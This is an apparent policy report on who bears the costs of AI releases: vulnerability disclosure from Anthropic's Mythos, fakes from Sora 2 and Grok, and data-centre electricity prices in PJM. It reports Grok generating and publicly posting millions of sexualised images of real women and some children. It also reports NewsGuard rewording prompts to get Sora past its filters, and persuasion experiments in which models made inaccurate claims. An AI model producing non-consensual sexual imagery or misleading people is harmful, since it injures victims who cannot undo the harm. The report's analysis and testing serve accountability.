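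Still, nobody disputes that repair is far behind. Between the two dates in the table, the models produced about 640 new candidates a week, Anthropic sent maintainers about 150 reports a week, and maintainers repaired about 23 flaws a week. At that pace, the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November would take almost four years to clear. The situation is probably better than this suggests, because many of the reports were recent, some were wrong, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

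In its May update, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. But Glasswing was only six weeks old, and maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average presumably leaves out slower repairs. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Organisations with staff repaired flaws much faster. Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells, repaired over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with a publicly available model. They were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The delay therefore depends heavily on who is available to make repairs, and funding could shorten it.

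### How cheap discovery harms outsiders

Suppose a program has 300 flaws, a new model can find them all in a day, and the maintainers can repair 5 a week. If everyone gets the model at once, the repairs take 60 weeks. Each flaw is open to attackers for 30 weeks on average, for a total of 9,000 flaw-weeks of exposure. If the maintainers get the model 20 weeks early, they repair 100 flaws before attackers get it. The other 200 are exposed for 20 weeks on average, and the total falls to 4,000 flaw-weeks.

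Repairing 10 flaws a week with no head start would do almost as well, with a total of 4,500. Doing both would bring the total down to 500. But if nobody maintains the program, a head start achieves nothing, because all 300 flaws are still there when the model goes on sale.

A repair also protects only the people who install it, and many organisations are slow to do so. Information Security Buzz (2026) reports that in Verizon's annual study of data breaches, the median time to fix a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were using, down from 38%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data end in October 2025, so the delays predate Mythos. Software flaws had by then overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a network.

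The losses fall on people such as the patients of a clinic with an old booking system, or a household whose router no longer gets updates. They bought nothing from Anthropic, and the price of its model doesn't reflect the risk to them. But a company that ignores a free update for a year shares the blame, because it could have prevented the break-in more cheaply than anyone else, as Coase would have pointed out. Its customers usually couldn't have prevented it, and the attacker often takes their data.

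Maintainers also lose time to security reports. curl gets more than one a day, double the rate of 2025. Stenberg spends almost every day on them, and writes that his wife has raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. The security mailing list for Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, mostly valid and often duplicates, according to Tom's Hardware. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

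Linux's documentation, which Slashdot quotes, says that several researchers using AI often find the same flaw on the same day. If researchers with similar tools keep finding the same flaws, attackers can probably find them too, and keeping an unrepaired flaw secret protects less than it used to.

The benefits to outsiders are also large. Stenberg estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, and every fix is available to all of them for free. The same model release can therefore exhaust a handful of volunteers and make billions of devices safer, so it is hard to say whether its total effect on third parties is good or bad.

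### What cannot be undone

A flaw in maintained software is among the most reversible harms, because it is permanently gone once the maintainer repairs it and users install the update. For this reason, Anthropic expects defenders to eventually have the advantage and sees the danger in an interim period when flaws are found quickly but repaired slowly.

Theft during that period is different. A bank can issue new card numbers, but nobody can make a stolen medical record private again.

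Old equipment is the other hard case. The software industry normally publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update. If the manufacturer has closed down or the device cannot receive updates, the flaw still becomes public but the device stays unpatched. The owner can then disconnect the machine, replace it or live with the risk. Replacing a cheap printer ends the danger for a modest sum, but a hospital or water plant may take years to find the money for a new scanner or controller.

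Anthropic could have cut off access to Mythos Preview at any time, as the host of any model can, but people would still have known about the flaws already found.

### Who got access and who did not

Anthropic, a private company, runs Glasswing as a staged release, so it decided who got access first. All eleven launch partners were American. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June and estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and health care organisations, which were mostly missing from the first group.

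Choosing whom to admit by the number of people at risk is sensible, but it leaves out small firms almost by definition. They still benefit when Microsoft or Mozilla repairs a product they use, but they get no help with software they wrote themselves, which nobody else will scan. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, but it had admitted only about 200 after two months.

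Public bodies and volunteers also had trouble getting access. Tech Brew (2026) cites an Axios report that CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, had no access in April. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), NATO and the EU's cyber agency ENISA got it in June. Stenberg signed a contract for access through the Linux Foundation's programme and waited for weeks, but never received it. Someone else eventually ran the scan of curl and sent him the results.

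Members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos without permission on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Fortune (2026) adds that the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was. They reportedly used the model regularly, but not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

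Nobody has linked this breach to any damage, but it happened when only about 50 organisations had access. Giving another organisation access protects more software, but it also gives outsiders another possible way to gain access.

Access was also commercially valuable. Three of the launch partners, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, sell security products. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic began working with its security partners in August to build a successor, Claude Mythos 5, into their products. Customers receive a suggested repair or an alert but can't instruct the model themselves, which reduces the risk of misuse. Other security firms could register their interest, but the partners already had a four-month head start.

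Price also limits who can use the model. Once the free credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 for each million tokens (pieces of words) that the model read and $125 for each million it wrote. Stamos said that Palo Alto Networks had spent about a million dollars searching its own code, which a start-up could hardly afford even if Anthropic gave it access.

The arrangement also brought Anthropic publicity and eventually sales. That makes staged release easier for a company to keep up than a pause, which brings in neither. It also gives the developer a reason to favour its best customers, and the firms it leaves out have no regulator to complain to. In October Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access according to their work, which is fairer to newcomers than access by invitation.

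### How much the head start was worth

By mid-2026, the figures did not show the wave of attacks that many people had feared. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 1,061 flaws found with AI tools. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the rate for flaws in general. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reported that Glasswing's findings had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, concluded that AI had mostly helped attackers do what they already did.

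These figures could mean that early access let defenders fix the important flaws in time, or that the danger was never so great. They are also incomplete, because VulnCheck can count a flaw as found with AI only if there is public evidence of how it was found, and criminals who find flaws with AI have no reason to publish that. Half of the flaws that attackers do use are now first attacked within 80 days of publication, down from 120 days a year earlier, though the figures don't link this change to AI.

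Anthropic could hold back only its own model, so the length of the head start depended on other developers. In June it expected many companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. At that gap, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI warned that the gap might not hold after a jump as large as April's, but if it held, little time was left when Anthropic counted 629 repairs out of 5,087 reports.

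So the head start helped companies like Mozilla that had people ready to use it much more than it helped volunteer projects. Most of Anthropic's support for open source has been for using AI. The August announcement added $35 million in credits for open-source security, but Stenberg wants the companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers. Credits can pay for AI-written repairs as well as more searching for flaws, and Torvalds has asked people who report flaws to send a repair too, but someone still has to check the repairs.

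In June the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, whose founding members contribute engineers and money. It gives open-source projects a shared response team and a single process for reporting flaws, which should reduce duplicate reports. Akrites will also fix critical packages that have no active maintainer. Delaying an AI model's release helps those packages only if someone uses the time to fix them.

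## Sora 2 and Grok, and the spread of fake video and images

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos so that others could prepare for it. In the autumn and winter of 2025, two other developers released tools for making realistic fakes and added important safeguards only after people complained. OpenAI's Sora 2 turned written descriptions into short videos with sound. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, altered photographs at users' request on X, xAI's social network.

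The two tools mostly did different kinds of harm. Grok made sexual images of real women and children, who can recognize themselves in the images but can't get the copies back. Sora's false news clips usually had no particular victim, but they mislead some viewers and leave others a little less sure about real footage. The evidence of harm is much stronger for the sexual images.

### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 in a free iPhone app with its own video feed. Although the app required an invitation, people downloaded it a million times in five days. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) shows that the company had planned for misuse. Filters checked the request and the finished video. Users could not request videos of public figures or upload photographs of people. Anyone who wanted to appear in videos recorded their own face and decided who could use it. Every video carried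 a visible moving label and hidden data about its origin.

OpenAI tested the filters on thousands of prompts designed to get past them. The filters stopped 98.4% of sexual videos that used a real person's likeness, and 95.5% of the political persuasion that OpenAI prohibits. If users made 100,000 attempts at the sexual videos, a 98.4% success rate would still let 1,600 through. The published results have no category for false news. OpenAI wrote that filters can't easily detect some deceptive content because it depends heavily on context, and that it was relying on labels and origin data to reduce the risk.

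NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested this weak point two weeks after the release (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). Its analysts chose 20 false claims then circulating, excluding any about named officials, and asked Sora for a video of each. If Sora refused, they reworded the request up to twice. Sora made 16 of the 20 videos, 11 at the first attempt. Most looked like news broadcasts. The analysts used a free online tool to remove the visible label in about four minutes, leaving only a slight blur.

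The test covered only twenty claims, and it shows what Sora would do for a persistent user, not how many users made such requests. But the watermark was clearly easy to remove. Within about a week, half a dozen websites offered to remove it, according to 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this "predictable", because the same thing had happened to earlier tools within hours of their release.

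The label didn't always help even when it stayed on. NewsGuard found three labelled Sora videos that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying left-wing protesters. They drew millions of views, and many viewers seemed to believe them. Chatbots often miss fake videos too. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that in a later NewsGuard test, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92.5% of Sora videos as fake, and Google's Gemini, which did best, missed 78%.

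OpenAI changed Sora quickly. In the first days, users filled the app with cartoon characters without their owners' permission, because OpenAI allowed this unless the owners objected. Three days after the release, Sam Altman promised owners more control. He wrote, in a post that Cartoon Brew reprinted, that with a product out, "we can do more than just theorize". In mid-October OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about fakes that showed him stealing from a shop and fleeing the police. A few days later it announced that all performers and other individuals could decide whether and how Sora portrayed them. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) reports that the announcement followed pressure from talent agencies and the actors' union.

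Some later changes made Sora less strict. At launch, OpenAI promised a visible label on all videos, but by March 2026 it promised one only on "many" in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI also let users upload photographs of other people if they declared that those people had consented, though videos made this way still carried a label when shared.

The next day OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The app ended on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the end date for the version that other companies could build on. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) explains that the product used a huge amount of computing power without earning enough to justify it, and had fallen behind competing models. The fakes would have done the same harm if Sora had made money. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that fights deceptive AI, complained that companies seem to change course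 for business reasons and not because of harm.

### Grok

The abuse on X began after xAI added an image-editing feature on 29 December 2025. Any user could ask Grok's public account to edit a photograph of a woman to show her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the following nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

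*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two estimates of how many of Grok's images were sexual. The New York Times used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of the images, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65% as sexualised, suggesting a total of about 3 million, and found 101 sexualised images of children, suggesting a total of more than 23,000.

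The figure for children comes from only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The total also depends on CCDH's definition, which included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither method, as described, separates women who objected from invented people or users who asked for pictures of themselves. The number of victims is uncertain, but it would be large even if most of the images were harmless. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 videos showing 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

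These estimates were possible only because Grok posted in public. Nobody counted what users made privately on Grok's own app and website. Bengio and colleagues say that cases of AI-made intimate images are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

On 8 January X limited image-making by Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images but did not protect women from harassers who subscribed. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X restricted the feature further on 14 January. X said Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. The account then ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website kept making sexual images.

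Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. By 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

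xAI may even have gained from the episode. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

### How far AI changes people's minds

The harm from false news is harder to measure because it consists of small changes in what many people believe. The best experiments are on text conversations, not video.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind, then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

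A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by almost 12 points. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training, they estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A single 200-word AI message, which is closer to what people see on social media, moved opinion by about 7 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

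The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive. But with those instructions, only 62% of the GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

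The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, though. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. So someone with a good case can use these methods as well as a liar can, and a rule against false claims would leave the models with most of their persuasive power. Fears about messages tailored to each voter also look exaggerated, since giving the model personal information added less than one point.

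*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The advantage disappeared after the researchers coached the debaters and then made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. The models had won because they could supply much more information in the same time. In a separate test over text chat, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

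These effects are large for a laboratory, but participants were paid to take part and gave the conversation their attention. The 2025 paper calls this a critical limit, because few people may choose to have a long political argument with a chatbot. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points on a 100-point scale and 40% of that lasts a month. If one voter in 50 has such a conversation, average opinion a month later has moved by 0.08 points, and the other side can use the same tool. The effect could grow, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A popular assistant that leaned one way would probably shift opinion more than a stranger's propaganda bot.

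This evidence doesn't show whether fake videos change anyone's opinion or vote, since millions of views show only that a clip spread. Sora made videos for all five of the Russian false claims that NewsGuard tried, including three about fraud in Moldova's September 2025 election. But Russian media had already spread the Moldova claims during the election, before Sora 2 came out on 30 September, so a better video generator may add less to an election campaign than people fear.

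Fake video may be more dangerous when it only has to fool people for a few hours. Rachel Tobac, a security specialist, showed 404 Media a convincing fake in which a woman tells a local news crew that she is going home because her polling place has closed. Persuasion experiments wouldn't detect this harm, because a viewer who is fooled doesn't change her opinions, only whether she votes. A correction the next morning comes too late for her to vote.

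### Safeguards that came late

The fixes that followed each release are the best evidence on whether speed mattered.

| Change | Days after release |
|---|---|
| Sora: Altman promises owners control over their characters | 3 |
| Sora: much stricter filters on characters | about 8 |
| Sora: indirect descriptions of a political leader stop working | 10 to 15 |
| Sora: no more videos of Martin Luther King Jr. | 16 |
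| Grok: image-making on X for paying users only | 10 |
| Grok: no revealing images of real people on X | 16 |

None of these changes needed a scientific advance. OpenAI's filters already recognised famous names, so adding King's would have been easy. OpenAI had deliberately left out historical figures, citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting them. It had also chosen its policy on cartoon characters before launch. Delaying the launch would have prevented those fakes only if OpenAI had used the time to ask the people affected.

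Altman's case for learning from the public is stronger for tricks nobody had thought of. On 10 October, NewsGuard got a likeness of Ukraine's president from Sora by asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief", and five days later the same request failed. Still, a few thousand testers could probably have found that trick. In the second week, the filters also became so strict that Sora refused Dracula and other public-domain characters, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*. A slower release might have avoided that mistake too.

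The case against xAI is clearer. Three months before Grok's new feature appeared, OpenAI had shown that a developer could refuse uploaded photographs of people and filter out sexual videos of them. If X had applied its mid-January rule from the start, it would probably have prevented most of the abuse on its public feed. This doesn't show that the race between developers caused the abuse. A company with no competitors could have released the same feature without a filter, because the people it harmed weren't paying for it. xAI lacked a reason to install a known safeguard, and a compulsory waiting period would not have provided one.

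Some problems would have remained however long the developers waited. Labels are easy to remove, and Farid expected someone to release a video model without safeguards soon.

### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

The European Union has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It began as an amendment to the EU's AI Act after the outcry over Grok, and the EU institutions agreed on it in May.

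The ban has three parts, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains. Companies may not sell an AI system whose purpose is to make such content. They also may not sell a system that lacks reasonable safety measures against it, so the ban also covers general image generators like Grok. Nobody may use an AI system to make such content. The ban applies to sound and video as well as pictures.

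Breaches of the ban carry fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Victims therefore have a legal claim even if they were never the developer's customers. On the first day, the European Commission also used a separate law to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep these apps off their services. A handful of app stores and search engines is easier to supervise than hundreds of small app makers, many of which may be outside Europe.

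The ban may miss much of what Grok did. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) describes it as covering an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. An image in which Grok put a woman in a bikini may fit neither description, although CCDH would have counted it. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so developers have to comply before they know exactly what counts as reasonable. Critics also say that many national authorities may lack the legal powers to enforce the ban, and that it requires victims to prove too much. One researcher wants whoever makes or shares an image to have to prove consent.

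The ban burdens new firms much less than a rule on all models, such as the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. It still falls more heavily on small firms that need a filter. If the filter and the staff to run it cost €300,000 a year, that would be 0.3% of revenue for a company earning €100 million and 30% for a start-up earning €1 million. But a start-up that sells software for translating contracts pays nothing under the ban, because its product can't make the forbidden images, whereas it would have to pay under a rule on all models. The ban is meant to close only those small firms whose business is making such images.

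Developers of open-weight image models may find it harder to comply because anyone who downloads a model can remove its filter. A regulator might decide that a removable filter is not a reasonable measure, and start-ups that build on free models would then have fewer to choose from.

The ban doesn't cover false news, and a similar rule for it would be much harder to write. An official can usually judge whether a picture is sexual and whether the person in it agreed, but a ban on misleading political videos would require someone to rule on which claims are true. The EU has instead required labels on deepfakes since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). AI systems must also add marks that other software can read. These marks can work only if social networks check for them when someone uploads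 a video, and Tobac has already seen tools that destroy them by changing a video's colour and brightness.

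## Data centres and who pays for electricity, water and emissions

Data centres are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and do older work such as storing files and streaming television. They can raise other people's electricity bills, draw on local water, and add to air pollution and carbon emissions. Utilities meter all the electricity that data centres use, so it is easier to measure than the harm from a fake video. Higher bills get most of the attention, but they fit the definition of an externality less well than pollution does.

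The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects the world's data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. One TWh supplies roughly 90,000 American homes for a year. The 2030 figure would be about 3% of the world's electricity, but the growth is concentrated. Data centres accounted for around half of the increase in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

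### How one price reaches every customer

PJM runs the high-voltage grid and wholesale power market for 67 million people in 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, DC. It pays power plants for the electricity they produce and for capacity, which is a promise to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys capacity in auctions where plant owners name the lowest price they would accept. It takes the cheapest offers first until it reaches the amount it wants at that price, and it pays every accepted plant the same price. Utilities and retailers pay the bill and pass it on to their customers.

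Suppose PJM needs 99 power plants. Ninety-nine owners would each accept $50 a day, and a hundredth wants $300. Customers pay 99 × $50 = $4,950 a day. If a new data centre adds enough demand to require one more plant, PJM has to accept the hundredth offer. All 100 owners then get $300 a day, and the total rises to $30,000. The data centre pays $300 of that, and the other customers pay $29,700, six times as much as before for the same 99 plants.

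*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, found that large new users, mainly data centres, raised the cost of PJM's 2026/27 capacity auction by 82.1% but the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7%.

The table gives prices and totals from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column shows the part that Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, attributes to data centres. The first two figures in that column are calculated from percentages in the New Jersey report, and Utility Dive reported the other two.

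| Year from June | Price per megawatt (MW) per day | Total cost | Part due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (64%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The last three auctions all reached or came close to a price cap, which limits how much extra demand can add to the total, so the falling percentages don't mean that data centres matter less each year. Without the cap, data centres would have raised the cost of the 2027/28 auction by 283% instead of 65.5%, according to the monitor's figures in the New Jersey report.

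About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 was for data centres that nobody had built yet. PJM buys capacity ahead of time, so it has to rely on forecasts, and customers pay for the forecast demand even if the data centres never open.

Despite high prices, PJM's latest auction attracted only 525 MW of new capacity and fell 6,831 MW short of its target. PJM (2026) says the shortfall thins reserves and raises risk but won't necessarily cause blackouts. A data centre can open in two or three years, whereas new gas plants in PJM have waited an average of 7.4 years from application to connection agreement. Turbine makers also have long order backlogs, and by some estimates a gas plant now costs about $3,000 per kilowatt, up from about $1,100 in 2022.

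### Whether data centres are to blame

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, mainly blame the grid operator PJM for the increase in capacity costs. They rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Monitoring Analytics (2026) also says that data centres don't explain the whole increase.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose PJM needs 98 power plants and has 99 cheap ones. A modelling error leads it to leave out one of them, and a new data centre raises the number it needs to 99. PJM now counts one cheap plant too few, so the price jumps. Removing either the error or the data centre would have prevented the whole increase. For the same reason, the monitor's $29.4 billion over four auctions and the $12 billion probably overlap. Fixing PJM's model could be the cheaper remedy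 for part of the problem.

Much of the extra money customers pay for electricity goes to the owners of existing plants and buys little extra supply. Customers lose roughly what the owners gain, so by Pigou's reasoning this is not an externality, just as higher rents would not be if wealthy newcomers moved to a town. It is still a large transfer from households that did nothing to cause it. Thinner reserves of generating capacity are a real externality, because any customer may lose power if the grid runs short.

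### The cost to a household

PJM's market monitor estimated that data centres added $10.48 to the wholesale price of each megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of that price (Utility Dive, 2026). A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours (0.9 megawatt-hours) a month would therefore pay about $9.40 more a month, or $113 a year. That is a little under 6% of the average Pennsylvania household's monthly bill of $166.73 in 2025.

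The estimate leaves out any effect on the price of electricity itself or on transmission, so the true figure may be higher. It also assumes that all customers pay the same amount per unit, which they don't. A utility that owns its power plants collects the higher capacity price as well as paying it, so its customers are partly protected.

Changes in electricity bills vary widely. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026) reports that New Jersey bills rose by $22.67 to $28.02 a month in June 2025, and that the state regulator called capacity prices "the main driver". If capacity prices explained the whole increase, the monitor's 64% figure for that year would put the data centres' share at $14 to $18 a month. In Maryland, the state's consumer advocate expected one utility's customers to pay $2.50 a month more in 2026/27 and another's to pay $3.36 a month less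 after credits.

The cost per unit of wholesale power rose 50.3% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. The monitor's breakdown implies that electricity itself accounted for about three-fifths of the increase and capacity for about a third. Data centres affect the price of electricity too, but so does the price of fuel.

The IEA notes that more demand can lower bills where a grid has spare plants, because a large, steady customer helps to pay for them. PJM no longer has that kind of surplus.

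### Fast releases and heavy use

A developer uses electricity to train the models it releases, to run experiments and to answer users' requests. Only training depends directly on how often it releases a model. Developers publish little about how they divide their computing power among these uses, and Gan assumes in modelling that half of it goes to research. The IEA wants developers to disclose more about their energy use.

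Suppose a developer uses 10% of its electricity for training released models, 40% for experiments and 50% for serving users. Releasing half as many models would save at most 5% of its electricity, if experiments and use stayed the same. If training took 30%, the saving would be 15%. Both figures are optimistic, because a developer that has already paid for its chips would probably use them for more experiments. A rule that delayed the sale of a finished model would save none of the electricity already used to train it.

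A new model can also need less energy for the same work. The IEA says the electricity needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If all ordinary internet searches were simple AI text queries, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Holding back an efficient model could therefore keep people on an older one that uses more power.

But people also do more with better models. Video generation, long reasoning and tasks that a model does by itself can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If the tenfold fall in energy per task applied to everything they did, they did about 15 times as much work. Frequent releases probably contribute to this by giving people more uses for AI, but the benefits to those people grow too. The developer also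 pays for most of the electricity, so it has a reason to drop products that use too much. OpenAI, for example, closed Sora, which needed more computing power than its earnings justified.

Speed does more damage through the construction of data centres. The IEA says that data centres grow much faster than the power system can, which could push up prices. If the same buildings had opened over ten years instead of three, power companies would have had time to build plants for them. Competition between developers is one reason for the hurry, since a company that expects to need more chips than its rivals won't want to wait for a power line. A 90-day wait before each release would barely reduce this problem unless it persuaded investors to build fewer data centres.

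### Carbon, polluted air and water

A regulator can't undo carbon dioxide emissions the way it can order a refund for households that have paid too much, and much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. The IEA expects emissions associated with data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes a year in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of the world's emissions from electricity.

Future emissions depend heavily on what power companies build now, because a gas plant can run for decades. A 1,000 MW plant that runs at 60% of its capacity and emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour releases about 2.1 million tonnes a year, or 63 million over 30 years. If AI needs less electricity than expected, the plant's owners will still want to run it whenever the price of electricity covers the cost of fuel.

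Some developers are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. The IEA expects 15,000 to 27,000 MW of gas generators at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand to cope with breakdowns and sudden changes in load. Generating power on site protects other customers' bills but exposes nearby residents to the exhaust. Groups in Memphis, Tennessee, have fought xAI's data centre over pollution and a lack of public oversight, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

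Power shortages can also weaken existing pollution limits. An oil-burning unit at the Wagner power station in Maryland is limited to 438 hours of operation a year. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) reports that by August PJM, the regional grid operator, estimated the unit had no hours left for 2026, and that the federal government has issued three emergency orders this year letting it run longer when the grid is short of power. PJM cited unusually hot and cold weather and the coming winter, so data centres may be only part of the cause. But grid operators will request such exceptions more often as supply tightens, and the people who breathe the extra pollution are not compensated.

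The harm from water use depends heavily on location. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and one that uses 100,000 gallons a day takes about as much as 330 American homes. That amount hardly matters beside a large river, but it could seriously affect a small town that relies on shrinking groundwater. Operators can use less water by cooling with air and refrigeration, but this usually takes more electricity, so a strict limit on water can increase emissions elsewhere.

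### Making large users pay for capacity

State regulators can set a special tariff for large users, with a long contract and a minimum payment. Suppose a data centre reserves 500 MW but uses only 200. At the latest auction price, 500 MW of capacity costs $59.3 million a year. If the data centre pays only for what it uses, it pays $23.7 million and other customers cover the remaining $35.6 million. Requiring it to pay for at least 80% of what it reserved cuts the other customers' share to $11.9 million and discourages companies from asking for power they may never need.

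A tariff like this doesn't stop new demand from raising the auction price for everyone. In the example with 100 plants, the data centre paid the full price for its plant, and the other customers still paid six times as much as before. To prevent this, the monitor's *Proposed backstop auction design* (Monitoring Analytics, 2026) would have data centres bring their own new power plants or buy 15 years of capacity in a separate auction, and would leave their demand out of the ordinary auction. In the example, other customers would go back to paying $4,950.

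In January 2026 the White House and 13 governors agreed that data centres should pay the full cost of new capacity bought in a special auction (Explaining the Grid, *Anatomy of a Delay*, 2026), but they could only urge PJM, the regional grid operator, to follow these principles. PJM's plan divided the cost among all the utilities and retailers in each zone, and so in practice among all their customers. In September the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the wholesale market, suspended the plan for five months, largely because of who would pay. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM delayed the auction.

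By November, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW instead of 6,800, because utilities had cut their forecasts of demand from large users (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The delay may therefore have saved customers from long contracts for plants they didn't need. The lower estimate also strengthens the monitor's case against charging households for data centres that exist only in forecasts. On 30 November, consumer advocates asked FERC to postpone PJM's next ordinary auction, due in December, because data centres could raise bills again (Monterose, 2026, *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns*).

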